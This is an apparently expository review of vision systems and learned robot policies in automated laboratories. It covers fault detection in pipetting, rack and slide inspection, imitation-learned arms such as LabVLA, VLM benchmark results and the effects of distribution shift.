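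When a well's PCA score falls outside the range, AEGIS sends the four cropped frames and the colour of the liquid to a VLM, Claude Opus 4.7. It does the same when the score is close to zero, which means that the tip detector found no tip in at least one frame. Setty and colleagues supply the colour because the VLM might otherwise report red liquid in an empty tip. The prompt asks for a sceptical, a routine and an expert assessment in one answer. AEGIS pauses the robot if the VLM reports a fault in any of them, but never because of the PCA score alone.

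### What the scores caught

Setty and colleagues first tested the PCA scores without the VLM, using recorded transfers with a 1,000-microlitre pipette. For each plate, they trained PCA on normal wells from all the other plates, set the threshold from one normal well on that plate and scored its remaining wells. The test plates were therefore new to the model, but the robot, camera and black panel were the same as in training.

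The scores flagged 23 of 36 planted faults, a recall of 64%:

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Only 25% of the liquid dispensed | 3 of 3 |
| Only 50% dispensed | 2 of 3 |
| Only 75% dispensed | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispenses, single or accumulating | 11 of 15 |
| Nothing dispensed | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 |

The scores also flagged 6 of the 10 normal wells. Of the 29 alarms, 23 were real, a precision of 79%. Flagging every well would have given a precision of 78%, because 36 of the 46 wells in the test were faulty. At this threshold, AEGIS flagged faulty wells (64%) hardly more often than normal ones (60%). Ten normal wells are too few for a firm estimate, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Even a rate of 31% would be a serious burden in a laboratory where faults are rare.

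The scores separate faulty wells from normal ones better than these results suggest. A randomly chosen faulty well scores higher than a randomly chosen normal well about 80% of the time. The main problem is the threshold, because a single normal well gives a poor estimate of the normal range on a new plate. Live runs use six wells, which should help, but there were too few runs for Setty and colleagues to report a false-alarm rate.

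The scores flagged 8 of 12 faults with red liquid, 7 of 12 with yellow and 8 of 12 with water. Setty and colleagues conclude that detection depends on the shape of what is in the tip rather than on its colour. That may be true, but it is hard to establish when the software also flags 60% of normal wells. Flagging wells at random at that rate would catch about 7 of every 12 faults.

Recall fell to 31% with a smaller, 20-microlitre pipette. More training examples didn't help, so Setty and colleagues blame the camera, which captures the thin tip with very few pixels. The resizing step may also hide small bubbles. If an 80 mm tip fills the height of a 48-pixel crop, each pixel covers 1.7 mm, more than the width of a typical air gap. In that case, a sharper camera would help only if the software also kept larger crops.

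### When sending every well to the VLM helps

In the live tests, the OT-2 ran with a planted fault five times under each condition. Setty and colleagues compared the default mode, in which the PCA score decides which wells go to the VLM, with a mode that sends it every well after calibration:

| Planted fault | Liquid | Default mode | Every well to the VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense | Red | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
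| Partial dispense | Yellow | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No aspiration | Red | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | Red | 5 of 5 | Not run |

A partial dispense of dye leaves a coloured column in the last frame. The VLM recognized this fault every time in the mode that sent it images of every well. The default mode probably missed some partial dispenses because their PCA scores fell in the accepted range, so the VLM never received their images.

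A missed aspiration leaves no such sign, because the last frame shows an empty tip, as it would after a normal transfer. The VLM therefore tended to accept the well. The frame taken in transit does show the fault, because the tip should be full at that point but is empty. Setty and colleagues conclude that PCA is better suited to this fault and that sending everything to the VLM misses some faults that would otherwise be caught.

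Their explanation accounts for the VLM's misses but not for the drop from three catches to two. Only the VLM can trigger a pause in either mode, so the three catches in the default mode also depended on its output. If the VLM answered consistently, giving it more wells to check could not make it catch fewer faults. The difference is one run in five, which could easily be chance. A more direct remedy would be to show the VLM only the transit frame and ask whether the tip contains liquid.

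Neither mode reliably detected faults with water. The VLM caught one fault, but with low confidence and the wrong label, and in another run it paused the robot on a normal well. Setty and colleagues attribute this to the low contrast of clear liquid in a clear tip when seen from the side, and to their webcam capturing the tip in too few pixels. They propose photographing the plate from above after the run, since the robot's moving frame blocks that view during pipetting. A prototype of this audit caught a partial dispense of water. The audit happens too late to save the well, but it can keep a bad result out of the data.

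### Halt time and cost

Across nine pauses, the robot stopped an average of 13.27 seconds after the failed dispense. AEGIS waits 4 seconds for the frames and about 5.5 seconds for the VLM's answer, then the robot continues to the next point in its program where it can stop.

In the demonstrations, the robot discarded its tip after each well, and it stopped at that step, before it could contaminate another well. Many programs use one tip for several wells to save time and plastic. With such a program, if each transfer took 5 seconds, the robot would fill two more wells before it stopped. A laboratory could add a wait after critical transfers, but waiting 10 seconds at all 96 wells would lengthen the run by 16 minutes.

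Each VLM check costs about $0.11. Setty and colleagues project a cost of $1.63 for a 96-well plate in the default mode and $10.33 if every well goes to the VLM. The lower estimate is based on AEGIS referring 15.7% of wells, which looks optimistic because its accepted range is so narrow. If normal wells vary as much as the calibration wells, at least half will need a check, which would cost about $5 per plate. Either amount may be small compared with the cost of the reagents.

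### Bubbles, with real and generated training images

AEGIS detected one of six air bubbles. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.6% accuracy in telling tips with bubbles from tips without them, using a setup that makes the task much easier for the software. After drawing up liquid, the robot holds the tip still at a fixed inspection point in front of a matte-black backdrop, where an industrial camera photographs it. Each image is 600 × 1,500 pixels, about 390 times as many pixels as one of AEGIS's crops. Each photograph adds less than 3 seconds to a transfer, so 96 transfers take up to about 5 minutes longer.

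Bubbles are rare in competent pipetting, so Liu and colleagues made them on purpose and also generated images of them. An image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, altered the liquid in real photographs to give different colours, levels and numbers of bubbles. It produced 3,600 candidates in about 30 minutes for $68, and 3,022 of them passed the team's checks. Liu and colleagues then trained the classifier on 2,240 images, varied the share of generated ones and tested it on 480 real photographs:

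| Generated share of training images | Accuracy | Errors in 480 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 2 |
| 50% | 99.4% | 3 |
| 75% | 99.2% | 4 |
| 100% | 85.0% | About 72 |

The sharp drop in the last row shows that generated images can't replace real ones here. The other rows are harder to interpret, because the training set still had 560 real photographs even when 75% of its images were generated. Liu and colleagues didn't report a test with those 560 alone, so the real photographs may account for nearly all of the model's performance.

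The test photographs and the real training images came from the same robot, camera, backdrop and collection effort and were split at random, so nearly identical photographs may appear in both sets. The team kept only 3,202 of about 7,000 captures. Their procedure discards blurred or badly framed images and those on which an early classifier was least confident, and that classifier labelled most of the rest. A monitor in daily use must also handle the kinds of image that were discarded, if only by requesting another photograph. The 99.6% is good evidence that the method works at this inspection point, but not that it would work on another robot.

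The study casts some doubt on the idea that a side view can't work with clear liquids, because one of its five liquid colours was transparent and the classifier made only two errors in the whole test. A bubble is easier to see than clear liquid left in a tip, but both have a boundary between air and liquid. AEGIS's failure on water may therefore be due more to its webcam and lighting than Setty and colleagues suggest.

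*An AI-Based Machine Vision System for Monitoring In Vitro Diagnostic Devices* (Tufo, 2025) also uses controlled optics, with the camera, a mirror and the lighting inside a machine that analyzes body fluids. Software checks whether the machine has picked up a tip, whether the tip is the right size and how much clear or red liquid it holds. Tufo reports high accuracy on all three tasks. The images of short tips show volumes from 0 to 200 microlitres in steps of 50, which are small enough to reveal a gross failure but not a 5% error. The training images came from the built-in camera, so these results apply to that viewpoint and lighting.

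### Inspecting racks after each placement

*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Liverpool system that checks placements made by a mobile robot arm. After the arm puts down a rack or plate, it moves a camera to a fixed viewpoint, and LIRA sends the image to a small VLM with a question such as "Has the white 8-hole rack been placed onto the holder properly?" The VLM answers true or false. If the answer is false, it also gives the direction of the error and whether the robot can correct it.

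If the rack is off to one side, the arm pushes it slightly in a programmed direction and checks again, repeating this until the VLM classifies the placement as correct. If the rack is rotated, the system stops and calls a person. A false alarm can make the robot push a correctly placed rack out of position. Anyone copying the design should limit the number of pushes.

Zhou and colleagues trained the VLM on a dataset they built of 540 images in which people had deliberately shifted or rotated the racks. Before training, its overall accuracy was 42.9%. It correctly judged whether a rack was in place 77.7% of the time, but identified the direction of the error only 25.5% of the time. Training raised overall accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 86.3% for a conventional image classifier trained on the same images.

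In another 200 tests with racks and plates that people had moved by hand, LIRA made 5 errors. Zhou and colleagues trace its mistakes to a rack that was nearly the same colour as its holder and to a cluttered background. They don't separate missed faults from false alarms, so readers can't calculate recall or precision. One of the two workflows includes 11 placements. If the 2.5% error rate applied to each placement independently, LIRA would make at least one error in about one run in four.

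These tests used the same kinds of racks and the same stations as the training images, under natural changes in lighting. The robot made no placement errors of its own during testing, so LIRA has detected only staged faults.

### Correcting misplaced glass

A flat glass slide is harder to see than a rack. *Closed-Loop Robotic Manipulation of Transparent Substrates for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Fontenot, Gorti and colleagues, 2025) describes ASHE, a system that loads 50.8 × 76.2 mm slides into a holder. ASHE works in the dark, with a blue lamp shining into the slide from the side. Light travels through the glass and escapes at the edges, so the camera records a bright blue outline.

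Two programs then check the slide's position. A geometric program fits rectangles to the slide and the slot and accepts the placement if they overlap by at least 90%. A neural network, trained on 1,990 photographs of good and bad placements, checks a close-up of the slide's edges. The system accepts a placement only if both programs do. Otherwise the arm throws the slide away and loads a new one.

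Fontenot and colleagues tested the programs on 36 deliberate misplacements. The neural network caught all 36. The geometric program caught 19 of the 20 large errors but none of the 12 medium or 4 small ones, largely because it flags a slide only when the overlap falls below 90%. A slide must move 7.6 mm lengthwise or 5.1 mm sideways to cross that threshold, and the small errors were under about 2.4 mm.

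In 130 ordinary reloads, the arm placed 128 slides correctly at the first attempt. ASHE detected both misplacements and replaced the slides successfully, and a person confirmed every assessment. ASHE also caught and corrected all 10 failures the team had programmed into the arm's movements. The two natural faults make this stronger evidence than staged errors alone would be, although two are too few to estimate recall.

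The training and test images all show slides of this size in the same holder under the same blue light. Fontenot and colleagues say that another size would require new training images, new gripper fingers and a new dispenser. A laboratory that switches slides should not rely on the 36 out of 36 result until it has made these changes.

### Reading an instrument's display

A camera can also check an instrument's settings. Joshi, Doloi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models as Universal Closed-Loop Sensors for Laboratory Instruments*, used a motor to turn the volume dial on hand-held pipettes. Slack and friction in the gears made the settings wrong by 0.56 microlitres on average and by up to 2.6, which would be 13% of a 20-microlitre setting. They pointed a camera at the pipette's display, had a VLM read it and used the motor to correct the difference. The display reached the target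 in every test, usually after two or three readings.

Joshi and colleagues did not train a model for this task. The same prompt worked on pipettes from three manufacturers, and only the camera mount had to change. This is better evidence that the method transfers to new equipment than a test on images from the training setup would be, although the camera had a close, fixed view of printed digits in every case. Each reading costs about $0.00025, roughly 1/400 of the cost of an AEGIS check.

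A trained digit reader is the main alternative. In *Affordable Vision-Enabled Robotic System Enhances Automation for Bioanalytical Labs*, Wilson reports an error rate of 1.69% for a YOLOv8 model trained on the displays of six instruments. If that rate is per digit, about 5% of three-digit readings would contain an error. The reported figures don't cover other displays.

A misread digit is especially harmful when the reading controls the motor. If the VLM reads 80 as 60 and the target is 60, the motor stops and the software records the setting as correct, although the pipette is still set to 80. A second check could compare the reading with the volume estimated from the motor's rotation. That estimate is accurate to within a few microlitres, so it would expose an error of 20. A correct reading confirms only the volume setting, and the pipette may still have no tip.

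## Controlling a robot arm directly from images

When images drive a robot arm, a software mistake can make the gripper close beside the vial or tilt a beaker too early, whereas a mistake in a system that only checks transfers leads to a missed fault or a needless pause. Most developers train image-driven arms by imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to reproduce the movements that people or scripted robots made in similar situations.

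### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning usually starts with a person repeatedly steering the arm through a task by remote control. A computer records the camera images, the arm's joint positions and the person's command many times a second. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), which describes a low-cost robot for biology laboratories, reports 100 demonstrations for each of 15 tasks, such as closing a centrifuge lid or putting a tube into a rack.

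Each recorded moment gives one training example. It consists of an observation o (the images, the joint positions and the instruction) and the action a that the person chose. The policy π predicts an action from the observation, and training adjusts the network to minimise the average over all examples of

‖π(o) − a‖²

This loss is the squared distance between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. If the person moved the gripper 4 mm right and 3 mm down, and the policy predicts 4 mm right and 1 mm down, the loss for that moment is 0² + 2² = 4.

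The training loss measures only how closely the robot's predicted movements match the demonstration. A 2 mm error adds the same amount to the loss in open air as at the rim of a vial, where it can knock the vial over, so a low loss is a poor predictor of how often the robot will spill.

Training with squared error also makes a policy predict the average of the demonstrated movements. If half the demonstrators steered left around a beaker and half steered right, the prediction with the lowest average loss goes straight into the beaker. Many newer policies avoid this by generating one plausible movement at a time instead of predicting the average.

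Most policies also predict a sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. If the arm takes 25 commands a second and a chunk holds 50, one image determines two seconds of movement. Chunks make the motion smoother and give the policy fewer chances to make a mistake. But if someone picks up the vial the arm is reaching for, the arm may keep moving towards the vial's old position for up to two seconds, unless the software discards the rest of the chunk when a new image arrives.

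### Why small errors grow

The policy is trained on images of situations that demonstrators reached, but in use it receives images of situations that its own movements have produced. If the gripper drifts 5 mm to the left of every demonstrated path, the next image differs a little from all the training images, so the next prediction is less accurate and the gripper drifts further. The demonstrations don't show how to get back, because skilled demonstrators rarely ended up there. Roboticists call this compounding error. It is a distribution shift that the policy itself causes, so it can occur even when nothing in the laboratory has changed.

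Suppose a pour takes 200 commands and the policy makes a serious error in one command in a thousand. If the policy always recovered at once, an average run would contain 0.2 bad commands. If it never recovered, every command after the first error would also be bad, and the average would be about 19, or about 70 for a task of 400 commands. As long as errors are rare, the average without recovery grows roughly as εT²/2, where ε is the error rate and T is the number of commands, so doubling the length of a task nearly quadruples the number of bad commands.

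Real policies fall between these extremes, and training can move them towards the better one. Demonstrators can deliberately start from bad positions. Alternatively, the policy can control the arm while a person supplies the correct command for each situation it reaches, and the developers add those examples to the training set.

### How LabVLA turns an image into a movement

*LabVLA* (Ren, Liu et al., 2026) presents a VLA model built for laboratory work. Its backbone is Qwen3-VL-4B, an existing VLM with about four billion parameters, which converts several camera views and an instruction into long lists of numbers. A smaller network, the action generator, combines these numbers with the arm's joint positions to produce an action chunk.

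Ren and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first converted recorded movements into discrete symbols, much like words, and trained the backbone to predict these symbols and answer questions about images. A VLM has not yet learned to predict movements, and Ren and colleagues say that attaching an action generator without this preparation makes training unstable. They then added the generator. Its training errors adjust only the generator, because using them to adjust the backbone would degrade the backbone's understanding of language and of rarely seen instruments.

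The generator uses a method called flow matching. In training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The generator receives the mixture and is trained to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement, with squared error as the loss. To move the arm, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in ten small steps.

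Suppose a chunk is a single number, the demonstrated movement is 4 mm, and the starting noise is −1 mm. The direction is then 5 mm, so each of the ten steps adds 0.5 mm and the result is 4 mm. If demonstrators passed a beaker on both the left and the right, some starting noise leads to the left route and some to the right. The same image can therefore produce different movements on different runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

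Laboratory demonstrations are expensive to collect, so Ren and colleagues generated theirs in simulation. Their software builds virtual laboratories from a library of 2,947 objects and combines simple skills, such as picking up a beaker, pouring from it and pressing a heater button, into procedures. It can run a procedure on 16 kinds of robot while varying the lighting, camera position and clutter. Each skill has its own check for success, and only successful runs enter the training data.

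This filter keeps bad examples out, but it probably also leaves few examples of recovering from a mistake. The liquid is also simplified to a coloured shape inside the vessel, which the software transfers to the target vessel once a pour counts as successful. A policy can't learn from this how a real stream splashes or runs down the outside of a beaker.

### LabVLA's scores in simulation and on a real arm

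Ren and colleagues tested LabVLA on six tasks from LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory, with 120 attempts at each. They compared it with eight other policies, of which π₀, a general-purpose VLA model, came closest. They also retrained X-VLA, a model less than a fifth of LabVLA's size, on their simulated laboratory data. The table gives success rates in scenes like those used for training:

| Task | LabVLA | π₀ | X-VLA with the laboratory data |
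|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 100% | 92.5% | Not run |
| Transport a beaker | 85.8% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Put a beaker on a heater | 83.3% | 90.0% | 68.3% |
| Open a door | 65.0% | 51.6% | 69.2% |
| Pick up labware | 49.2% | 21.7% | 26.7% |
| Pour liquid | 43.3% | 37.5% | 59.2% |

LabVLA averaged 71.1% over the six tasks, and π₀ averaged 63.3%. In scenes with altered layouts or objects, LabVLA scored 70.0%. However, LabVLA averaged 65.3% on the five tasks that it and the retrained X-VLA were both tested on, and X-VLA averaged 64.3%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the data, as Ren and colleagues suggest by calling data a central bottleneck. A group that already has a working policy might gain more from laboratory demonstrations than from a new architecture.

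Pouring was LabVLA's weakest task. Ren and colleagues point out that the tilt has to be precise and that the policy gets no feedback on the liquid's level. The robot's position barely changes during a pour, and the outcome depends on a liquid surface that is hard to see, so more demonstrations alone may not be enough.

On a real Franka arm, Ren and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks and ran each policy 50 times per condition. LabVLA completed 86% of pours on a clear bench. With extra objects on the bench and the target outside the area used in the demonstrations, it completed 72%. These rates are higher than the simulated ones, but the tasks and success criteria differ, so this doesn't show that real pouring is easier. With only 50 runs, a measured rate of 86% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 93%.

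On a clear bench, LabVLA averaged 86.5% over the four tasks, and DreamZero, another general policy, averaged 87.0%. The laboratory training gave no visible advantage here, perhaps because 50 demonstrations of the exact task were enough for every policy. Ren and colleagues do not report poured volumes or spills, and they name work with real reagents as a next step.

### Adding a planner and a checker

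A policy on its own doesn't report whether a step has worked, so *BioProVLA-Agent* adds other models to check. A language model splits a written protocol into steps and gives each one a condition that must hold beforehand, such as an open centrifuge lid, and another that must hold afterwards, such as a tube in the rotor. A vision-language model compares the camera image with the first condition before the arm moves and with the second when it stops. If a check fails, the system can repeat the step, change the order of the steps, look again or call a person.

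The VLM judged 62 of 75 test images correctly, or 83%, when the system gave it notes and example pictures of success and failure. Without them, it judged 55 correctly. A three-step workflow needs six checks, and if errors are independent, all six would be correct in about 32% of runs at the measured rates. The results don't separate missed faults from false alarms, so the VLM's recall is unknown.

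The conditions themselves may be wrong before the VLM checks an image. *BioProVLA-Agent* compared the language model's output with human annotations, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The best model scored 0.71 for the actions but only 0.44 for the conditions before a step and 0.46 for those after it. Some mismatches may be differences in wording, but a person should still review the conditions before the first run, because even an accurate image check can't protect the experiment if the condition is wrong.

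The arm and its hardware cost about $800 to $850. The best policy closed the centrifuge lid every time, put small tubes into their rack 65% of the time and poured waste liquid into a bottle 37% of the time. *BioProVLA-Agent* does not report the volumes poured or whether the tube held real liquid. It also gives two different pouring scores, 33% and 52%, for one of the comparison policies under normal lighting, so small differences on this task deserve little weight.

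For longer workflows, the reported score is the share of steps completed rather than the share of complete runs. Loading a tube into the centrifuge takes three steps and scored 57%. A run that opened and closed the lid without inserting the tube would score 67%. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps gives an estimated 27% or so chance of completing the whole sequence. There are no results for the arm and the checker working together, so the benefit of checking remains untested.

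RoboChemist (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also combines a VLA model with a VLM. According to *BioProVLA-Agent*, the VLM plans the steps, provides visual guidance for the movement and assesses the outcome. If the system saves this guidance, people can see in the image whether the wrong beaker was marked. A policy working without visual guidance leaves no record of which beaker it was aiming for.

### Moving the wrong weight correctly

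A policy can carry out a movement well and still choose the wrong object. *Labference* (2026) measures movement and choice separately in a simulated weighing task. A sample of unknown mass sits on a balance, and the robot must add one weight (10, 20, 50 or 100 g) to reach a target total. If the display shows 150 g and the target is 160 g, the robot should add the 10 g weight.

| System | Runs | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
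|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, a VLA model | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5, a VLA model | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| Control by a GPT model | 10 | 100% | 80% |

Neither VLA model chose the correct weight more often than random guessing among the four would (25%), even after training on 180 demonstrations of the task. In one run, the display showed 170 g and the target was 180 g, but the π₀.₅ policy moved the 100 g weight onto the pan. The policies also chose the same weight repeatedly as the required mass changed, which suggests that they had learned how to move a weight but not how to use the display to choose one.

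When π₀.₅ chose correctly, it completed the task in 8 of 10 runs, the same proportion as the GPT system. The two systems therefore differed in this test almost entirely in how often they chose correctly. The comparison is rough because the systems faced different sets of trials and the GPT figures are the investigators' own summary.

The GPT system also needed about 30 minutes of computation per trial for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation pauses while a model computes, but a real reaction would continue, so the system would be too slow to respond to a flask that is heating up.

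A reasoning model could choose the weight and a VLA model could move it, but *Labference* lists its test of such a system as pending. For this task, neither model needs to make the choice. If the balance sends its reading over a cable, ordinary software can subtract the reading from the target in one line of code.

### Long procedures and fine tolerances

A procedure with several steps can succeed much less often than each step does individually. If seven steps are independent and each succeeds 95% of the time, all seven succeed in about 70% of runs (0.95⁷). For the whole procedure to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.3% of the time.

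Success falls more steeply in LabUtopia, which simulates moving fluids and reactions among 200 substances and has tasks at five levels of difficulty. According to results cited in *Labimus* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), success in long procedures fell from 99% at the first sub-step to under 2% at the seventh. If those figures count the runs that had succeeded up to each point, the later steps succeeded only about half the time on average. AutoBio, a set of 16 simulated biology tasks, had a similar result, which Wu and colleagues summarise as small failures of precision that accumulate over several steps.

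Steps in a real procedure are rarely independent. A beaker set down 1 cm off target is harder to grasp next time, which makes the overall success rate lower than the product of the steps' separate success rates. Failures can also cluster, for instance on an afternoon with strong sunlight, and then more runs finish without a failure than that product predicts.

A monitor that triggers a retry can recover much of the loss. If each of the seven steps succeeds 95% of the time, as before, and the monitor catches 80% of failures and allows one retry, the success rate rises to 98.8% per step and 92% for the whole procedure. About 7% of runs would still contain a failure that the monitor missed. This calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that the robot can try again, which is usually true after a missed grasp but not after it has poured a reagent into the wrong flask.

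A robot can complete every step of a procedure and still produce an unusable result. Labimus is a simulated organic chemistry bench for a humanoid robot with multi-fingered hands. It has more than 30 working objects and six basic operations, including opening a balance door and scooping powder. The operations are combined into a seven-step weighing procedure taken from real laboratory instructions. Labimus simulates each grain of powder as a small solid body, and the balance display updates as grains land on the pan. Wu and colleagues tested three policies on it, under standard conditions and with changed lighting and textures.

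Wu and colleagues found that policies which completed a task could still miss the required tolerance. A weighing counts as precise only if the final mass is within 0.001 g of the target, which is 2% for a 50 mg target. A robot that opens the door, scoops and deposits the powder, and closes the door, but leaves 53 mg on the pan, has finished the sequence with an error of 6%.

How much this matters depends on whether the software uses the actual reading. Chemists often weigh out an approximate amount, write down the exact mass and adjust the other quantities to match. The error does little harm if the software records 53 mg and scales the recipe, but it becomes a silent failure if the software records the 50 mg specified in the protocol.

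### What multimodal models misjudge in a laboratory

Policies such as LabVLA are built on VLMs, and systems such as BioProVLA-Agent use VLMs as checkers, so their errors matter in both designs. *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 multimodal models on 1,000 questions about images and videos of real chemistry laboratories. Experts wrote all the questions without help from AI. Three chemists not involved in the work averaged 93.3 out of 100, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.2.

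The table shows six of the eleven kinds of question. The best score in each row comes from whichever model did best on that kind:

| Question | Chemists | Best model | Average of 28 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the part to grip or operate | 88.0 | 34.5 | 9.7 |
| Draw a workable path for a movement | 91.0 | 48.9 | 34.7 |
| Identify equipment or a reagent | 96.7 | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| Judge safety and standard practice | 95.0 | 76.7 | 41.1 |
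| Recognise the state of an experiment | 93.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 |
| Follow an operation in a four-second clip | 94.4 | 82.4 | 65.7 |

Models did worst at marking small parts, such as the tip of a stopcock. Their score of 9.7 measures the overlap between the region the model marked and the one experts marked, so the typical answer hardly touched the right place. A model can correctly name a separating funnel and still be unable to show a robot where to grip its tap.

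Average scores on questions about equipment, safety and states are only about ten points above 30.4, the score expected from guessing on the multiple-choice image questions. GPT-5.5 scored 28.3 on safety, but a single model's score is imprecise because there are 60 questions of each kind.

Lin and colleagues also asked models to order the steps in videos about 50 seconds long. Three strong models scored between 44 and 48 from the video, but between 92 and 96 when they received an expert's written description as well as the question. They mainly struggled to tell from the images where one step ended and the next began, which a checker between steps also has to do.

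Specialised training didn't close the gap. ChemVLM-8B, a model trained for chemistry, had the lowest overall score of the 28 models, 28.4. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model learns little about glassware on a bench from diagrams of molecules. RoboBrain2.5-8B, built for robots, scored 45.3, slightly below the 47.1 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model with the same architecture. Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger relative of LabVLA's backbone, scored only 4.1 at marking the part to operate. LabVLA's further training may have improved on that score, but BEAKER did not include LabVLA.

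These scores measure how well a model answers questions about stored images in one attempt, so they can't be read as success rates for a robot. Lin and colleagues have not measured whether models with higher scores perform better on a real arm. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better. Anyone choosing a VLM as a checker should test it on photographs of their own bench.

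### Choosing between end-to-end and modular control

The best argument for end-to-end control is that it saves work when tasks change. Ren and colleagues taught a real arm each new task with 50 demonstrations, without measuring the glassware or programming a grasp. In a research laboratory that changes its protocols every few weeks, this could make it practical to automate steps that would otherwise be left to a student.

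A learned policy can also adjust when a beaker moves during the task. If it uses only colour images, it doesn't need the depth readings that glass makes unreliable. But it still has to detect the glass in those images, and it gives no warning when it can't.

Modular control lets an engineer calculate in advance whether a movement has enough room. Suppose a stream 2 mm wide must enter a vial with a 20 mm opening. Its centre can be up to 9 mm from the centre of the opening. If the position estimate is accurate to 4 mm, the alignment of camera and arm to 2 mm, and the arm to 0.5 mm, the worst-case error is 6.5 mm and the stream still enters the vial. With a 12 mm opening the limit drops to 5 mm, so the engineer needs to improve the estimate or use a funnel. A learned policy has no separate error figures to add up, so the engineer has to measure its accuracy in repeated trials, and another vial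 may require new ones.

The results also favour modular control where the task stays the same. The slide-loading system ASHE placed 128 of 130 slides correctly at the first attempt, while the best policy in *BioProVLA-Agent* placed small tubes correctly 65% of the time. The tasks and hardware differ too much for a direct comparison, and ASHE's designers built its lighting and holder for a single object. But a fixture that holds a tube in a known place costs less than the failures it prevents, and many laboratory tasks can be arranged in this way.

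A laboratory can divide a procedure between a learned policy and ordinary software. The learned policy suits steps such as opening a lid or carrying an empty beaker, because a failure is easy to see and the robot can try again. Ordinary software that reads barcodes, balances and temperature probes should select the sample, set the volume and determine whether to heat. Pouring is harder to assign because flexible control would be most useful there, but LabVLA did worst at it. Until policies improve, a robot that must deliver a known amount should use a pump or a pipette, or pour onto a balance whose reading can stop the pour.

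## When the laboratory differs from the training data

A camera system learns its task with certain lamps, a camera in one place, one brand of vial and a limited range of liquids. All of these change in the ordinary running of a laboratory, for example when a cleaner knocks a tripod, someone orders a cheaper vial, or a new project brings in coloured reagents. Some of these changes, known as distribution shifts, stop the robot at once, while others leave it running on wrong readings.

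### Appearance, geometry, objects and chemistry

A shift in appearance, such as from new lamps, condensation or a different bench surface, changes how the scene looks but not where things are. When the camera steers an arm, the failure is often easy to see because the gripper closes on air, but errors in camera measurements usually stay hidden. Suppose a monitor follows a reaction by the average brightness of the liquid, and a replacement lamp is 10% dimmer. Every reading drops by about 10%, and the curve looks as smooth as before. Condensation on a vial scatters light much as a cloudy suspension does, so a monitor may wrongly report solid in a clear solution.

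The geometry shifts when the camera, the robot or an instrument moves. The image stays sharp and well lit, so nothing in it looks wrong. A moved robot can be harder to notice than a moved camera. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a robot's base moves 5 cm, every object moves 5 cm relative to the arm, but only the arm appears to move in a fixed camera's image. A mobile robot that parks slightly off its mark at a bench has this problem.

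If a detector doesn't recognise a new type of vial, such as an amber one, it draws no box and a well-designed run stops. A new vial that the software recognises but that has different dimensions is worse, because the error is silent. If the new brand has an inner diameter of 23 mm instead of 25 mm, its cross-section is 415 mm² instead of 491 mm², and software that still uses the old figure overstates every volume by 18%.

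A shift in chemistry puts something unfamiliar in the vessel, such as a new colour, foam or an unexpected precipitate. If software without a label for foam counts 5 mm of it as liquid in the 25 mm vial, it adds about 2.5 mL to the reading. A self-driving laboratory produces such shifts by design, because it tries mixtures that nobody has made before. An unexpected precipitate may be an especially interesting result, but a program that can only classify samples as "dissolved" or "not dissolved" will probably record it as leftover starting material.

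### How a 2-degree tilt shifts a reading by two wells

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a 96-well plate from 0.5 m. The software uses a fixed calibration, a stored rule that converts each pixel into a position on the bench. Someone bumps the bracket and the camera tilts by 2 degrees. The estimated position then moves by

500 mm × tan 2° ≈ 17 mm

The wells are 9 mm apart, so the error is nearly two wells. If the tilt runs along the rows, the software measures a spot close to A3 instead of well A1. Ten of the twelve columns still give plausible readings because the measured positions fall on other wells. Only the last two columns, where the software measures past the edge of the plate, are likely to give strange values.

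A tilt of about 1 degree is enough to cause an error of one well. Pouring can require even more accuracy. In the earlier example, the stream aimed at a 20 mm vial opening had 2.5 mm to spare, and a tilt of 0.3 degrees at this distance causes an error that large.

In a modular system, an engineer can measure the camera's new position and correct the calibration. A learned policy has no separate calibration to correct, because it learned the relation between camera and arm from demonstrations recorded at one camera position. Li and colleagues calculate that turning the camera by 5 degrees moves the target by 21 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide. They also cite an experiment in which moving the base by about 3 cm halved a policy's success.

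### Losses measured in simulation

The largest tests of such shifts use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with household objects. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten policies that already did well on these tasks and changed one factor at a time. Two of the policies below are versions of the same model, OpenVLA-OFT, with and without a camera on the robot's wrist:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π₀ |
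|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

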